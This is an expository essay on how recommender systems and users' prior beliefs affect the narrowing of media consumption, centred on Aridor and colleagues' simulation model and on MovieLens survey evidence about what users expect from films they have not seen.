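# Recommender systems and the narrowing of what users try: short-sighted choice and preference learning in very large catalogues

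## Choosing from a catalogue too large to try

Someone who watches one film a week will see about 500 films in ten years, from a catalogue of tens of thousands. GroupLens (2023), a research group at the University of Minnesota, released data from its film recommendation site MovieLens covering 87,585 films and 200,948 users. The average user had rated 159 films, less than 0.2% of the total. The data include only people with at least 20 ratings, so the average for everyone who ever signed up is probably lower, though people also watch films that they never rate. Either way, people try only a small fraction of the films available, and they have to choose which ones to watch before they know how much they would value most of them.

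Her choices then shape what she knows. She learns something about westerns from watching a good one, but almost nothing about musicals. If she always picks the film that looks best at the moment, she may settle into a small part of the catalogue and never find out whether she would have liked the rest. Researchers have observed this narrowing even among people who were not following recommendations, although critics often blame recommender systems for it. Whether recommenders make it worse or better is an empirical question.

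A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items from a catalogue for a particular user. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a personalised filter that guides users to relevant items in a large space of options. The software uses records of past use to suggest items that resemble the ones a user liked (content-based filtering) or items that people with similar histories liked (collaborative filtering). Large services now use neural networks that process the whole sequence of what someone has watched.

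*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) puts Netflix's United States catalogue at about 7,000 titles in October 2025. The homepage shows each user a personal selection in rows, and the great majority of the viewing that starts from recommendations starts in the first ten titles of the top ten rows, which is 100 titles, or under 2% of the catalogue. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who were all Netflix employees during the project, report in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* that recommendations account for roughly 80% of viewing hours. One of the two sources they cite for this figure dates from 2015, so the share may be older than the viewing hours they apply it to. The figure also counts where viewers pressed play, so it doesn't show what they would have watched if the homepage had been blank.

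A recommendation can help a user by bringing a title to her attention and by giving her information about how much she will like it. Zielnicki and colleagues use a single term for both effects in their statistical model. The theory below covers only the second effect.

### Goods that a user has to try

In *Advertising as Information* (1974), Nelson restated his 1970 distinction between search and experience qualities. A shopper can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspecting the product before she buys it. She can judge an experience quality only afterwards, and Nelson's example is the taste of a brand of canned tuna. Most products have both kinds. A user can read a film's length and language on its page, but has to watch the film to find out how much she enjoys it. Here, an *experience good* is an item whose value a user learns only by consuming it.

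Nelson's shopper buys a brand of tuna again if she likes it, and most of her power over the seller comes from that repeat purchase. But few people watch the same film every week, so trying a film is useful mainly for what the viewer learns about others like it.

Before trying an item, a user has a *prior belief* about it, which has two parts. The expected value is the average of what she thinks the item might be worth to her, weighted by how likely she finds each possibility. The uncertainty is how widely those possibilities spread, usually measured by the variance. The sixth film in a familiar series and a first feature by an unknown director can have the same expected value but very different uncertainty. Users' prior beliefs about the same items also differ because of upbringing, friends or what they happen to have read, and these differences are called *prior heterogeneity*.

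The user cannot see true values, so she chooses based on expected ones. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *The Ex-Ante View of Recommender System Design*, give an example with three items whose true values to a user are 1, 2 and 3. She expects them to be worth 3, 2 and −2, so she chooses the first. It is the worst of the three, but it was the right choice given the information she had. Recommender research has mostly tried to predict true values, the ones a user would report after watching. Aridor and colleagues argue that designers should also predict what she believes beforehand, because she chooses based on those beliefs.

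A user makes a *myopic choice* when she takes the item with the highest expected utility now and gives no weight to what she would learn from it. This is not necessarily foolish, since working out the value of an experiment across thousands of titles is hard and most people do not attempt it. But she then learns about her own tastes only as a by-product. *Preference learning* means discovering, through consumption, tastes that were stable all along. It differs from a change in taste, where the watching itself alters what she likes.

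### Narrow users and similar users

"Filter bubble" is the popular phrase for what may go wrong, but it is too broad. Albert and colleagues coded 40 empirical studies and found that researchers variously used it to study the items a system shows, what users do, and what users want. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions without disagreeing about any fact. *Narrowing* here refers to what users do. A user's consumption narrows when it concentrates on similar items over time.

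*Homogenisation* occurs when different users come to consume the same items. This can happen without any one user's diet becoming narrow, and vice versa. If Ana watches only westerns and Ben only musicals, each has a narrow diet, but they have no film in common. If they both switched to the same list of twenty prize-winners from twenty genres, their diets would be broad but identical.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) quantify the distinction in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*. They place every item on a line according to its genre, then compute the mean and variance of the positions of the items each user consumed. The average of those variances over all users is *intra-user diversity*, which measures how broad a typical person's consumption is. The variance of the users' means is *inter-user diversity*, which measures how far apart people are. When everyone consumes the same number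 of items, the two add up to the total variance of everything consumed, so the total alone cannot show whether each person's tastes are broad or people's tastes simply differ from one another.

### The model

To test whether narrowing can arise without a recommender, Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2020), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated users choosing from a catalogue under uncertainty, both with and without recommendations.

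The value of item n to user i is

x(i,n) = v(i,n) + β · v(n)

Here v(n) is the *common value*, which is the same for all users and reflects qualities like competent acting or a script that makes sense. The *idiosyncratic value* v(i,n) is particular to one user, who might have grown up near where the film is set or strongly dislike the lead actor. The two values are statistically independent. The number β is the *weight on common value*. When β = 0, common value has no effect and one user's experience is no guide to another's. Users largely agree when β is high.

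From here on, β is the weight on the common part of an item's value, so raising β makes valuations less idiosyncratic. The paper's wording is easy to misread, because Aridor and colleagues call β the "degree of idiosyncrasy" of valuations when they list the simulation settings. Their 2019 paper defined β the opposite way, with an item's value equal to β times the idiosyncratic part plus (1 − β) times the common part.

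If the common and idiosyncratic parts vary equally across items, the correlation between two users' values for the same item is β²/(1 + β²). This is 0.14 at β = 0.4, 0.5 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 5.

The similarity between items depends on their positions on a circle. The distance d between two items is the number of steps along the shorter way round, so in a catalogue of 200 the first and last items are neighbours and no two items are more than 100 steps apart. The values of items d steps apart have correlation ρ^d, where ρ is the *similarity correlation*, a number from 0 to 1. With ρ = 0.5, neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and items three steps apart have a correlation of 0.125. With ρ = 0.9, even items ten steps apart have a correlation of about 0.35. With ρ = 0, the values of different items are uncorrelated.

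Each user begins with normal (bell-curve) beliefs about every item. She expects the common part to be zero for every item, so any difference in what she expects from two items comes from her beliefs about her own taste. Those starting expectations are drawn at random, separately for each user and each item. This last assumption is a little odd, because a user may begin by expecting a lot from one film and very little from a nearly identical one, even though she believes the two have similar values.

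Her choices then follow a fixed cycle. She scores every item that she has not yet tried:

score = expected value − ½ · γ · variance

She takes the item with the highest score. The number γ is her *risk aversion*, the degree to which she marks an item down for being uncertain. For example, one film might have an expected value of 1 and a variance of 1, and another an expected value of 0.8 and a variance of 0.25. A user with γ = 0 considers only expected values and picks the first film. With γ = 1 the scores are 0.5 and 0.675, so she picks the second, safer film. The switch comes at a γ of about 0.53. At the start γ makes no difference, because every item is equally uncertain and loses the same amount. It begins to matter once she has learned more about some parts of the circle than about others.

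After consuming the item, she learns its exact value to her and revises her beliefs about the rest. The change in her beliefs about untried items is a *learning spillover*. In Aridor and colleagues' example, a user who enjoys *The Matrix* then thinks better of *The Matrix Reloaded* but hardly changes her mind about *La La Land*. Because the beliefs are normally distributed, the revision has an exact formula. After her first item, the expected value of an item d steps away changes by ρ^d times the surprise, which is the first item's true value minus the value she expected. The variance of her belief about the item d steps away shrinks by the fraction ρ^(2d). If ρ = 0.5 and the first item is 1 point better than she expected, the expected value of its neighbour rises by half a point and the variance falls by a quarter. For the item two steps away, the expected value rises by a quarter of a point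 and the variance falls by about 6%.

A disappointment lowers her expected values for nearby items, just as a pleasant surprise raises them. Both reduce the variance by the same amount, because she learns about the neighbourhood whether or not she likes the item.

She then uses her revised beliefs to score the remaining items and chooses again. Throughout, she updates her beliefs about her tastes, but the tastes themselves stay fixed. The model can therefore represent preference learning and narrowing in what users do, but not the kind of filter bubble in which users come to want different things.

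### Three regimes

Aridor and colleagues run the same kind of population under three regimes, which differ only in the information behind the choices.

With *no recommendation*, a user has her starting beliefs and whatever she has learned from the items she tried.

Under *recommendation*, the system has the exact common value v(n) of every item from the outset, as if it had already gathered ratings from a very large public. It also has the user's starting beliefs and receives the values she gets as she goes along, but it does not have her idiosyncratic values v(i,n). It uses this information to recommend the item that now has the best score. Aridor and colleagues note that the outcome would be the same if the system simply gave her the common values and let her update her own beliefs. A recommendation therefore serves as information, and she follows it because she would choose the same item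 herself if she had the common values.

The *oracle* has the true value of every item to every user, including the idiosyncratic part, and gives each user her best remaining item in each period. No real system could do this, but it provides the *oracle benchmark*, the choices a user would make if she knew everything. Narrow choices are hard to judge without this benchmark, because even a perfectly informed user will cluster somewhat around the things she likes when similar items have similar values. Only narrowness beyond the oracle's can count as a sign that she lacks information.

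In the middle regime, the recommender has more information about users than it did in the 2019 paper. There it had neither users' beliefs nor their idiosyncratic values, and it gave everyone the same list of common values. Users were also indifferent to risk. The two papers' results are closely related but not interchangeable.

### The simulation and its limits

In the 2020 simulations each user makes 20 choices from a catalogue of 200 items. For every combination of settings, Aridor and colleagues simulate 100 populations of 100 users. The settings come from this grid:

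| Setting | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| γ | risk aversion | 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1, 5 |
| σ | standard deviation of values, and so a user's initial uncertainty | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 |
| ρ | similarity correlation | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| β | weight on common value | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1, 2, 5 |

The full grid has 900 combinations, which makes nine million simulated users.

They record four outcomes. The distance between consecutive choices shows whether a user is taking smaller and smaller steps, which they treat as a sign of a filter bubble. *Diversity* is the average distance between all pairs of items she consumed, divided by the size of the catalogue. Picks scattered at random would score about 0.25, and twenty items in an unbroken row would score 0.035. *Homogeneity* compares two users' lists by the Jaccard index, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. Two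 people who each picked 20 items at random out of 200 would share two on average, for an index of about 0.05. *Realised welfare* is the average value a user got from the items she consumed, as opposed to the value she expected.

These results all come from simulations rather than proofs. Aridor and colleagues note that a long chain of choices, each depending on what the earlier ones revealed, is very hard to solve on paper when every item's value is tied to every other's. They use normally distributed beliefs because these at least make the updating exact. A simulation shows how the model behaves only at the settings someone tried. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, from Princeton's CITP, makes the general point that such results describe a model and not a real platform. It also defends the method because simulation isolates the variables of interest,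 which live services seldom allow.

When Aridor and colleagues show how an outcome changes with ρ, they pool the runs over all values of γ, σ and β, which makes the direction of the result more trustworthy than its size. Each grid value counts equally, though users with γ = 5 are presumably not as common as users with γ = 0.3. The extreme values also have large effects. With γ = 5, an item with σ = 4 is marked down by 40 points, or ten standard deviations, counting only the idiosyncratic part of its value. And because values at σ = 4 spread sixteen times as widely as at σ = 0.25, the high-σ runs will tend to dominate any average of welfare.

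The simulated catalogue is also small relative to the number of choices each user makes. A simulated user tries 10% of it, whereas the average MovieLens user in the GroupLens data had rated under 0.2% of the items available. Aridor and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100 and 500 items and found qualitatively similar patterns. This is somewhat reassuring, but 500 items is still far fewer than the 87,585 in the GroupLens data.

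The model also simplifies similarity by placing items on a circle, where each item has exactly two nearest neighbours and a user who wants to move away gradually can go only left or right. Real films resemble each other in many respects at once, so someone might get from westerns to musicals through films that share a composer. Everyone in the model agrees on which items are alike, but the similarity that a real system computes does not always match what its users perceive.

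In the simulation, each item gives pleasure only once. This assumption fits films fairly well, songs poorly, and groceries hardly at all. A listener who can return to a favourite album has less need to find a new one, so her listening may be narrow for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The simulated user also has to consume something in every period, so recommendations can change what she consumes but not how much. Netflix viewers can choose to watch nothing, and Zielnicki and colleagues include that option in their own model.

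Finally, every user in a given run follows the same decision rule with the same γ. In *From Monolith to Mosaic*, Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera object to this practice in recommender simulations generally, because it overlooks real differences in how people decide. Users in a run differ in their tastes and initial expectations, but they are all equally cautious, and none of them ever tries something just to see what it is like.

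## How different starting beliefs lead users to different items

Different starting expectations can send people with the same tastes to different items. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical tastes, and each would get 2 points of value from a certain western and 2 from a certain musical. Ana grew up with westerns, so she expects 1 point from the western and 0 from the musical, and Ben expects the reverse. Ana watches the western, which beats her expectation by a point. If the similarity correlation ρ is 0.5, she now expects half a point more from the westerns most like it. Ben watches the musical, is just as pleasantly surprised, and expects more from similar musicals. Neither has learned anything about the other's genre, and their next choices will probably differ even more.

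The model of Aridor and colleagues draws users' starting expectations independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ̄ ("sigma-bar"). σ̄ measures prior heterogeneity, which is how much users disagree before watching anything. If it is zero, all users expect the same from every film. A separate parameter, σ, measures how far a film's true value may lie from what the user expected.

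### Beliefs against early experience

With 200 items, chance alone gives every user some strong favourites. The highest of 200 such draws averages about 2.75σ̄, the second highest about 2.4σ̄ and the twentieth about 1.3σ̄. A user who makes 20 choices could therefore fill her list with films she already expected to like, without using anything she learned along the way.

Watching a film can change that list because it also shifts her estimates of similar films. The estimate for an immediate neighbour moves by ρ times the surprise. An average neighbour starts at zero, so its estimate must rise by about 1.3σ̄ to displace even the twentieth film on her list. To become her next choice, it must beat her second favourite, which takes a surprise of about 2.4σ̄/ρ.

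The table shows the size of that surprise for a user who ignores risk (γ = 0) and whose values have no common part (β = 0), and the chance that her first film surprises her that much.

| σ̄ compared with σ | Surprise needed, ρ = 0.5 | Chance | Surprise needed, ρ = 0.9 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.48σ | 32% | 0.27σ | 39% |
| Half | 2.4σ | 0.8% | 1.3σ | 9% |
| Equal | 4.8σ | under 0.001% | 2.7σ | 0.4% |

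When starting beliefs are weak, a user stays near her first film if it is even mildly good, so early experience decides where she goes. If her beliefs are widely spread, she moves on to her second favourite almost regardless of how the first film turns out. Because these beliefs are drawn independently, her favourites, and therefore her choices, are scattered around the circle and have little to do with other users' favourites. In the extreme case, two users would share about two films out of 20, the same as if both had picked at random.

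All this is inferred from the formulas, not from simulations. Aridor and colleagues do not list σ̄ among the settings they varied. They did vary σ, so the ratio between the two may have changed a good deal from run to run, but their pooled results do not show its effect. The arithmetic also covers only one step, whereas surprises can add up over 20 choices.

### Correct beliefs and mistaken ones

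Two people can disagree about a film before watching it because they will enjoy it differently, or because at least one of them is wrong about how much they will enjoy it. These two kinds of disagreement have quite different consequences.

In the model, the true idiosyncratic values are centred on what the user expects, so a film from which she expects 2.75 is worth 2.75 to her on average. With σ̄ = 1, a user who worked down her list of 20 favourites and learned nothing would get about 1.75 per film, against zero for random picks. Her starting beliefs therefore carry information about her taste, and if they lead her to a small part of the catalogue, that part may suit her.

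Now suppose her expectations contain some error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a person who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average, because the top option is likely to be one whose value was overestimated. The online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser is disappointed by that much on average.

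A larger catalogue increases the disappointment. With 200 worthless films, it would average 2.75. If half the variance in her expectations were error and half real information, she would expect 2.75 from her favourite and get about 1.4. A user who knew how unreliable her impressions were could halve them all in advance and be right on average, which the users in the model have in effect already done.

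When a user overrates a film, she watches it, learns what it is worth to her and revises her opinion. She doesn't get this chance with a film she underrates, because she doesn't choose it. Suppose a film is worth 2 to her but she expects −1. She expects at least 1.3 from each of twenty others, so she never gets to it. Even if she enjoys its nearest neighbour one point more than she expected, with ρ = 0.5 her expectation for the underrated film rises only to −0.5.

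Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the *hot stove effect*. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that people who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and novel ones. This bias can look like a dislike of risk or change, even in people who dislike neither.

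*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the bias can arise without complete avoidance. In its example, a learner twice tries an option whose results have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the first two results average above zero, she tries it ten more times; otherwise, she tries it only once more. She then averages all the results. An initial average of +1 falls to about 0.17 after the ten extra tries, while an initial average of −1 rises only to about −0.67 after the single extra try. Over many such learners, the final average is −0.141, and 58.7% end up below zero, though none of them mishandles her evidence.

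Allowing for sample size removes only part of the problem. Denrell's Bayesian learners do this, and their beliefs are correct on average across all learners, but most still end up with beliefs that are too low. Those who start low stay a little low, while those who start high keep sampling and their beliefs spread out. A minority end up far above the middle, which offsets the low beliefs of the majority in the average.

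In the model, unlike in Denrell's set-up, one viewing reveals a film's exact value, so a user's lasting errors concern films she has never tried. Whether she ever corrects them may also depend on who decides what she tries. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a provider who chooses the goods or bundles that a consumer experiences. The consumer learns most about her tastes from single goods, because she can tell their effects apart.

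### What MovieLens users expected

Ratings cannot settle which reading is closer to the truth, because people rate what they have already seen. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) records what users expect of films they have not seen. From March 2023 to May 2024, users were shown a row of eight films on the MovieLens homepage and asked whether they had seen them. For any film they had not seen, they could give the rating they expected, from half a star to five stars, and how sure they were, from 1 to 5. The films were a mix of popular, highly rated, recent and random titles, along with some from the user's own top hundred recommendations.

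Most people ignored the question. The team made 3,004,020 requests and got 28,457 expectations from 3,199 users, covering 7,518 films. Another 19,182 users never gave one. The team found no sign that people answered more readily for popular films, but those who answered are presumably keener on films than most.

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares the ratings users expected to give films with the ratings they gave at least a day later, in 551 cases from 277 users. The expected and later ratings had a correlation of 0.69, and the later rating was on average only 0.02 stars lower. Films that users expected to rate three stars got 3.1 on average, and films they expected to rate five stars got 4.5.

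The rating scale produces some of that half-star shortfall, which looks like the optimizer's curse, because users who predict the maximum can't rate a film higher than they expected. At the other end of the scale, films that users expected to rate half a star averaged 0.7. The most confident predictions show a clearer sign of error. For the same expected rating, the later rating fell short by 0.40 stars more when users were completely sure than when they were least sure.

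Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, also found expectations to be correct on average in an earlier MovieLens survey. They compared 402 expectations with later ratings and estimated a slope of 1.007, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they forced the line through zero. If ratings average about 3.5 stars with a spread of one star, random guesses with the right average would give a slope of about 0.92, so Chen and colleagues' star-by-star comparison is the better test.

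The expectations also differ a great deal in ways that a platform's data do not explain. Chen and colleagues predicted all 26,020 distinct expectations from all the data available to the platform, including the films' popularity and genres, the users' histories and several predicted ratings, and explained 31% of the variance. Some of the rest is noise, but probably not most of it, because when people answered twice about the same film at least a month apart, their answers had a correlation of 0.80. The unexplained part also had a correlation of 0.44 with the later rating. So much of the difference in users' prior beliefs on MovieLens seems to reflect knowledge of their own tastes, as the model assumes.

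Users' starting beliefs also seem to vary widely. Among the films that users went on to rate, expectations had a standard deviation of about 1 star for titles from the recommender's top hundred and about 1.5 for the broader sample. The errors in these expectations had a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 stars. Taken at face value, these figures make σ̄ at least as large as σ, which corresponds to the last row of the table above, where starting beliefs dominate. Some of the spread in expectations comes from the films' general reputation, which everyone shares, so the real ratio of σ̄ to σ must be lower.

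The main weakness in all this evidence is that it lacks ratings for films users didn't watch. Users later rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars and 0.6% of those they expected to give one. Low expectations therefore went almost untested, which is the condition for the hot stove effect. Chen and colleagues reweighted their sample to resemble the unrated films, and the correlation rose slightly to 0.75. But this works only if people who watched a film despite low expectations were otherwise like those who didn't watch it, and they may have watched it because a friend had just praised it. An experiment that assigned films to people would avoid this problem.

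Chen and colleagues also cite psychological evidence on the other side. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from a description of the event. In Chen and colleagues' own study, the machines did at least as well as the users on old films with very many ratings.

### Where the expectations come from

Users' starting beliefs about a film depend partly on its fame. In the 2022 survey, Aridor and colleagues found that users expected more from films with many ratings and were surer about them. They were also surer about sequels, but did not expect them to be better. In the model, by contrast, users start out equally uncertain about every film. Cautious MovieLens users would lean towards famous films and sequels from the beginning, which pushes them towards the same titles before any recommender is involved.

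In the survey, users also had closer expectations of films with more similar attributes, a pattern not included in the model's starting expectations. The effect is modest. Films in the same franchise are more similar than other pairs, and this extra similarity would shrink the gap between a user's expectations of two films by about a tenth of a star. The survey drew on films that MovieLens already ranked highly for the user, so expectations may cluster more strongly across the whole catalogue. The more they cluster, the more similar a user's favourites will be, and her starting beliefs can then make her choices narrow before she has learned anything.

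The remaining sources of users' starting beliefs are mostly guesswork, because the dataset records what people expected but not why. Chen and colleagues suggest that these sources include trailers, friends and a director's earlier films that the user saw but never rated.

### Why an accurate recommendation can change nothing

A recommender that ignores users' beliefs can suggest a good film without changing what they watch. Suppose a user expects 2 from film A, −1 from film B and 1 from film C, and is equally uncertain about all three. The system has their common values, which are −0.5, 1.5 and 1 respectively. If it ranks by common value alone, it recommends B. With β = 1, she adds B's common value to her own expectation, which raises her estimate for B to 0.5. She still expects 2 from A, or 1.5 if she also learns its common value, so she watches A anyway. A system that took her beliefs into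 account would have recommended C, which rises to 2 and beats A once she knows the common values of both.

The opposite failure is to recommend something the user was going to watch anyway. Aridor and colleagues give the example of a user who has just enjoyed *John Wick*. A system can predict quite accurately that she will like *John Wick: Chapter Two*, but she has probably worked that out for herself. In the dataset paper, they conclude more generally that a recommendation is worth nothing to a user unless it changes her choice. This is a little too strict for real services, where a reminder can save her searching, but it explains why predicting ratings well is not enough.

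A platform could also improve its predictions by asking people what they expect. When Chen and colleagues added users' expectations to all the machine's information, the average squared error in predicting the later rating fell by 26%. Summaries of what the same users had expected from other films gave no detectable improvement, so the platform would have to ask about each film it might recommend. On MovieLens, almost 99% of such questions went unanswered.

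## How learning from similar items narrows consumption

A user's starting beliefs decide her first choice, and each item she tries then changes what she expects from the others. In the model of Aridor and colleagues, a single experience moves her estimate for an item d steps away by ρ^d times the surprise. She cannot simply add up these changes over several experiences, because two films that resemble a third usually resemble each other too, and she would count some of the evidence twice.

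### Combining several experiences

The model avoids double counting with the standard formulas for normally distributed beliefs:

new expected values = starting expected values + C · T⁻¹ · surprises

new covariances = starting covariances − C · T⁻¹ · C′

A covariance measures how strongly two values move together. Items d steps apart have covariance σ²ρ^d, and an item's covariance with itself is its variance. T is the table of covariances among the items she has tried. C holds the covariances between the untried items and the tried ones, and C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying by T⁻¹, the inverse of T, is the matrix version of dividing by T.

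The first formula applies all her surprises so far to each untried item, weighting them by the item's similarity to those she has tried and discounting them where they overlap. The second starts from her original uncertainty about the item and subtracts the part that the tried items account for.

Suppose σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and the user has tried the items on both sides of an untried one. If she had tried only one of them, her estimate for the untried item would move by half the difference between how good the neighbour was and how good she expected it to be, and the variance would fall from 1 to 0.75. With both, her estimate moves by 0.4 times each difference, and the variance falls to 0.6. If both neighbours were a point better than she expected, her estimate rises by 0.8 points, less than the full point she would get by adding the two separate effects.

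If she has instead tried two items in a row, her estimate for the next one along depends only on the nearer of the two, because the nearer one already reflects everything the farther one has in common with the untried item. A user moving along the circle one item at a time therefore judges each new item by the last one alone. This follows from the ρ^d rule, but real viewers presumably take more than the last film into account.

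### The four-item example

Aridor and colleagues illustrate the process with four items on a circle, numbered 0 to 3. Items 1 and 3 are neighbours of item 0, and item 2 is two steps away. As before, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The user expects zero from every item, so she has no favourite and happens to try item 0.

| | Expected value if item 0 is worth +0.5 | Expected value if item 0 is worth −0.5 | Variance in both cases |
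|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 and 3 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 3/4 |
| Item 2 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 15/16 |

After the good experience, the neighbours have a higher expected value and a lower variance than item 2, so every user chooses a neighbour, whether she is risk-neutral or cautious.

After the bad experience she faces a trade-off. Item 2 has the higher expected value, so a risk-neutral user crosses the circle to try it. But she is less uncertain about the neighbours, and a cautious user may prefer them for that reason. Using the score from the model, expected value minus ½ · γ · variance, she stays near item 0 when

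−0.25 − ½γ · 3/4 > −0.125 − ½γ · 15/16

Moving the γ terms to the left and the numbers to the right gives

½γ · (15/16 − 12/16) > 0.25 − 0.125

γ · 3/32 > 1/8

γ > 4/3

A user with γ above 4/3 stays close to something she disliked because she knows what to expect there.

The same algebra gives a threshold of 2y / (σ²ρ(1 + ρ)) for any disappointing first value −y. The threshold doubles from 4/3 to 8/3 if the first item is worth −1, and drops to about 0.6 for the original disappointment if ρ is 0.9. Of the five levels of risk aversion in the simulations, only γ = 5 is above 4/3. A user that cautious would stay after any disappointment smaller than 1.875, and only about 3% of first items are worth less than −1.875.

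The example leaves out prior heterogeneity, which gives users favourites elsewhere in the catalogue. When prior beliefs are as widely spread as true values (σ̄ = σ), a risk-neutral user hardly ever stays near her first film, even with ρ = 0.9. A very cautious user can still cluster there, because trying the first film reduces the markdown on each neighbour by ½γρ²σ², which is about 2 points when γ = 5 and σ = 1. The first film then has to beat her expectations by only about 0.4 points, rather than 2.7, to keep her nearby, and roughly a third of first films do.

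### Shrinking steps

Aridor and colleagues' first finding concerns the distance between consecutive choices. When ρ = 0, this distance stays constant over time and is the same under no recommendation, recommendation and the oracle. Finding a good item then teaches the user nothing about its neighbours, so the user has no reason to stay nearby. The benchmark for choices that ignore similarity is 50 steps, the average distance between two random items on a circle of 200.

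When ρ is above zero, users' steps get shorter over time without recommendations and longer under the oracle. Users who receive recommendations take longer steps than users without them, but shorter steps than under the oracle. Raising ρ or γ makes consumption without recommendations even more local.

Users keep moving until they find something good and then tend to stay near it, so the average step shrinks as more of them settle. Suppose a risk-neutral user initially expects zero from every item, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and her first item is worth 1. She then expects 0.5 from each neighbour and tries one of them. There is a 28% chance that it is worth less than zero, but even then she stays, because she still expects 0.5 from the other neighbour. She leaves only if both are worth less than zero, which has an 8% chance, or below 0.1% with ρ = 0.9. If her first item had been worth less than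 zero, she would have left at once.

The oracle's steps probably lengthen for a different reason. When similar items have similar values, a user's best items tend to sit close together around one or two peaks in value. The oracle recommends those first, then moves on to lower peaks scattered around the circle.

The oracle's choices also cluster more when ρ is high, and Aridor and colleagues call any clustering beyond the oracle's *over-exploitation*. Suppose ρ = 0.9 and a user's first item is worth 1. She expects 0.9 from its neighbours and about zero from anything far away. In a catalogue of 200, about 37 items are typically worth more than 0.9 to her, but she doesn't know which. The oracle picks the best of them wherever they are, while she takes a neighbour, which is the right choice given what she knows. If she likes it, she has another reason to keep choosing nearby items.

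When ρ = 0, the diversity of everything a user consumed is the same in all three regimes. When ρ is above zero, diversity falls in every regime, but most without recommendations, and the gap widens as ρ and γ rise.

Both measures can be high for a user who has only two narrow tastes. If a user consumed ten neighbouring items on one side of the circle and ten on the opposite side, her diversity score would be 0.26, slightly above the 0.25 of someone who picked at random. If she alternated between the two groups, her steps would be close to 100, the longest possible. This flaw probably matters less for averages over thousands of simulated users than for judging any one person's history.

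Aridor and colleagues built the model to explain narrowing that researchers had already observed on MovieLens, so reproducing it is only weak evidence for the model. A better test is whether people apply what they learn from one item to similar items.

### Do people generalise by similarity?

Aridor and colleagues drew their learning rule partly from research on takeaway food. In *Exploration in the wild*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,613,967 orders by 195,333 customers of an online delivery service, an average of about eight orders each. They found that customers used restaurants' features to guide their exploration towards promising ones. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* describes what appears to be the same data, which came from Deliveroo and covered 30,552 restaurants and 180 types of cuisine in 197 cities during February and March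 2018. The orders are good evidence of how people pick somewhere new, but there are few per customer, some may be repeat orders from a restaurant the customer liked, and they cover too short a time to show whether anyone's diet narrows.

Research on camera shopping shows in more detail what people do after good and bad news about a product. In *You Can Lead a Horse to Water*, Hodgson and Lewis (2025) use the term *spatial learning* for how shoppers use the products they have examined to judge others with similar attributes. In their 2020 working paper, they followed 967 people shopping online for a digital camera in late 2010, and described 357 cameras by price, zoom, resolution and display size. The average shopper viewed about 5.6 products.

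Hodgson and Lewis could not observe whether a shopper liked a camera, so they used other people's purchases as a clue. If viewers rarely bought a camera whose price and specifications looked attractive, its page had probably revealed some flaw. After viewing such a camera, shoppers took a bigger step, meaning that the next camera they viewed differed more on all four attributes. The paper's text and regression results give different effect sizes, but in both, a one-standard-deviation drop in a camera's purchase index lengthened the next step by at least 12% of the average. Shoppers remained farther from the disappointing camera two and three products later, as one would expect from the model if users are risk-neutral.

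The shoppers' steps also shrank, from about 60% of a standard deviation in log price early in the search to less than 50% at the end. In *Zooming In on Choice*, Bronnenberg, Kim and Mela (2016) had already found that each person searched within a small part of the range of attributes, and that early searches strongly predicted what kind of camera they would buy. However, someone who wants one camera has good reason to finish by comparing close substitutes. Film viewers aren't working towards a final purchase, so we can learn less about them from the shrinking steps than from the jumps.

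To check the explanation, Hodgson and Lewis fitted two statistical models, one in which shoppers learn about a product from similar ones and one in which they do not. Only the first reproduced both the jumps and the gradual approach to the chosen camera. It estimates that only about 40% of the variance in what a shopper does not know about a camera comes from the part that similar cameras share. So if a camera turns out better or worse than she expected, her estimate for even a second camera with identical specifications would move by about 0.4 times the difference. If films are anything like cameras, the simulations with ρ = 0.9 overstate how much users learn about one film from another.

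The same learning that keeps people in one area also helps them find good products. Hodgson and Lewis simulated shoppers who made no inferences across products. With the number of cameras they viewed held fixed, these shoppers got 12% less utility from what they bought, and would have had to view about 25% more cameras to make up the difference. When they could choose how long to search, they lost 5.6% after search costs. Shoppers who inferred too much also did worse. Recommending a camera much better than others like it could lower their utility by up to 2.5%, because they then expected too much from the similar ones.

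Books come closest to the situation in the model, since most people read a book once and then choose another. Gong, Boorman and colleagues (2026), in *Individual curiosity modulates exploration in sequential book selection*, studied 2,083,630 ratings by 35,478 Amazon readers. Consecutive books became more similar over time, and readers chose a more similar book next when they had rated the last one highly. Their ratings also rose over time, which fits with readers learning what they liked.

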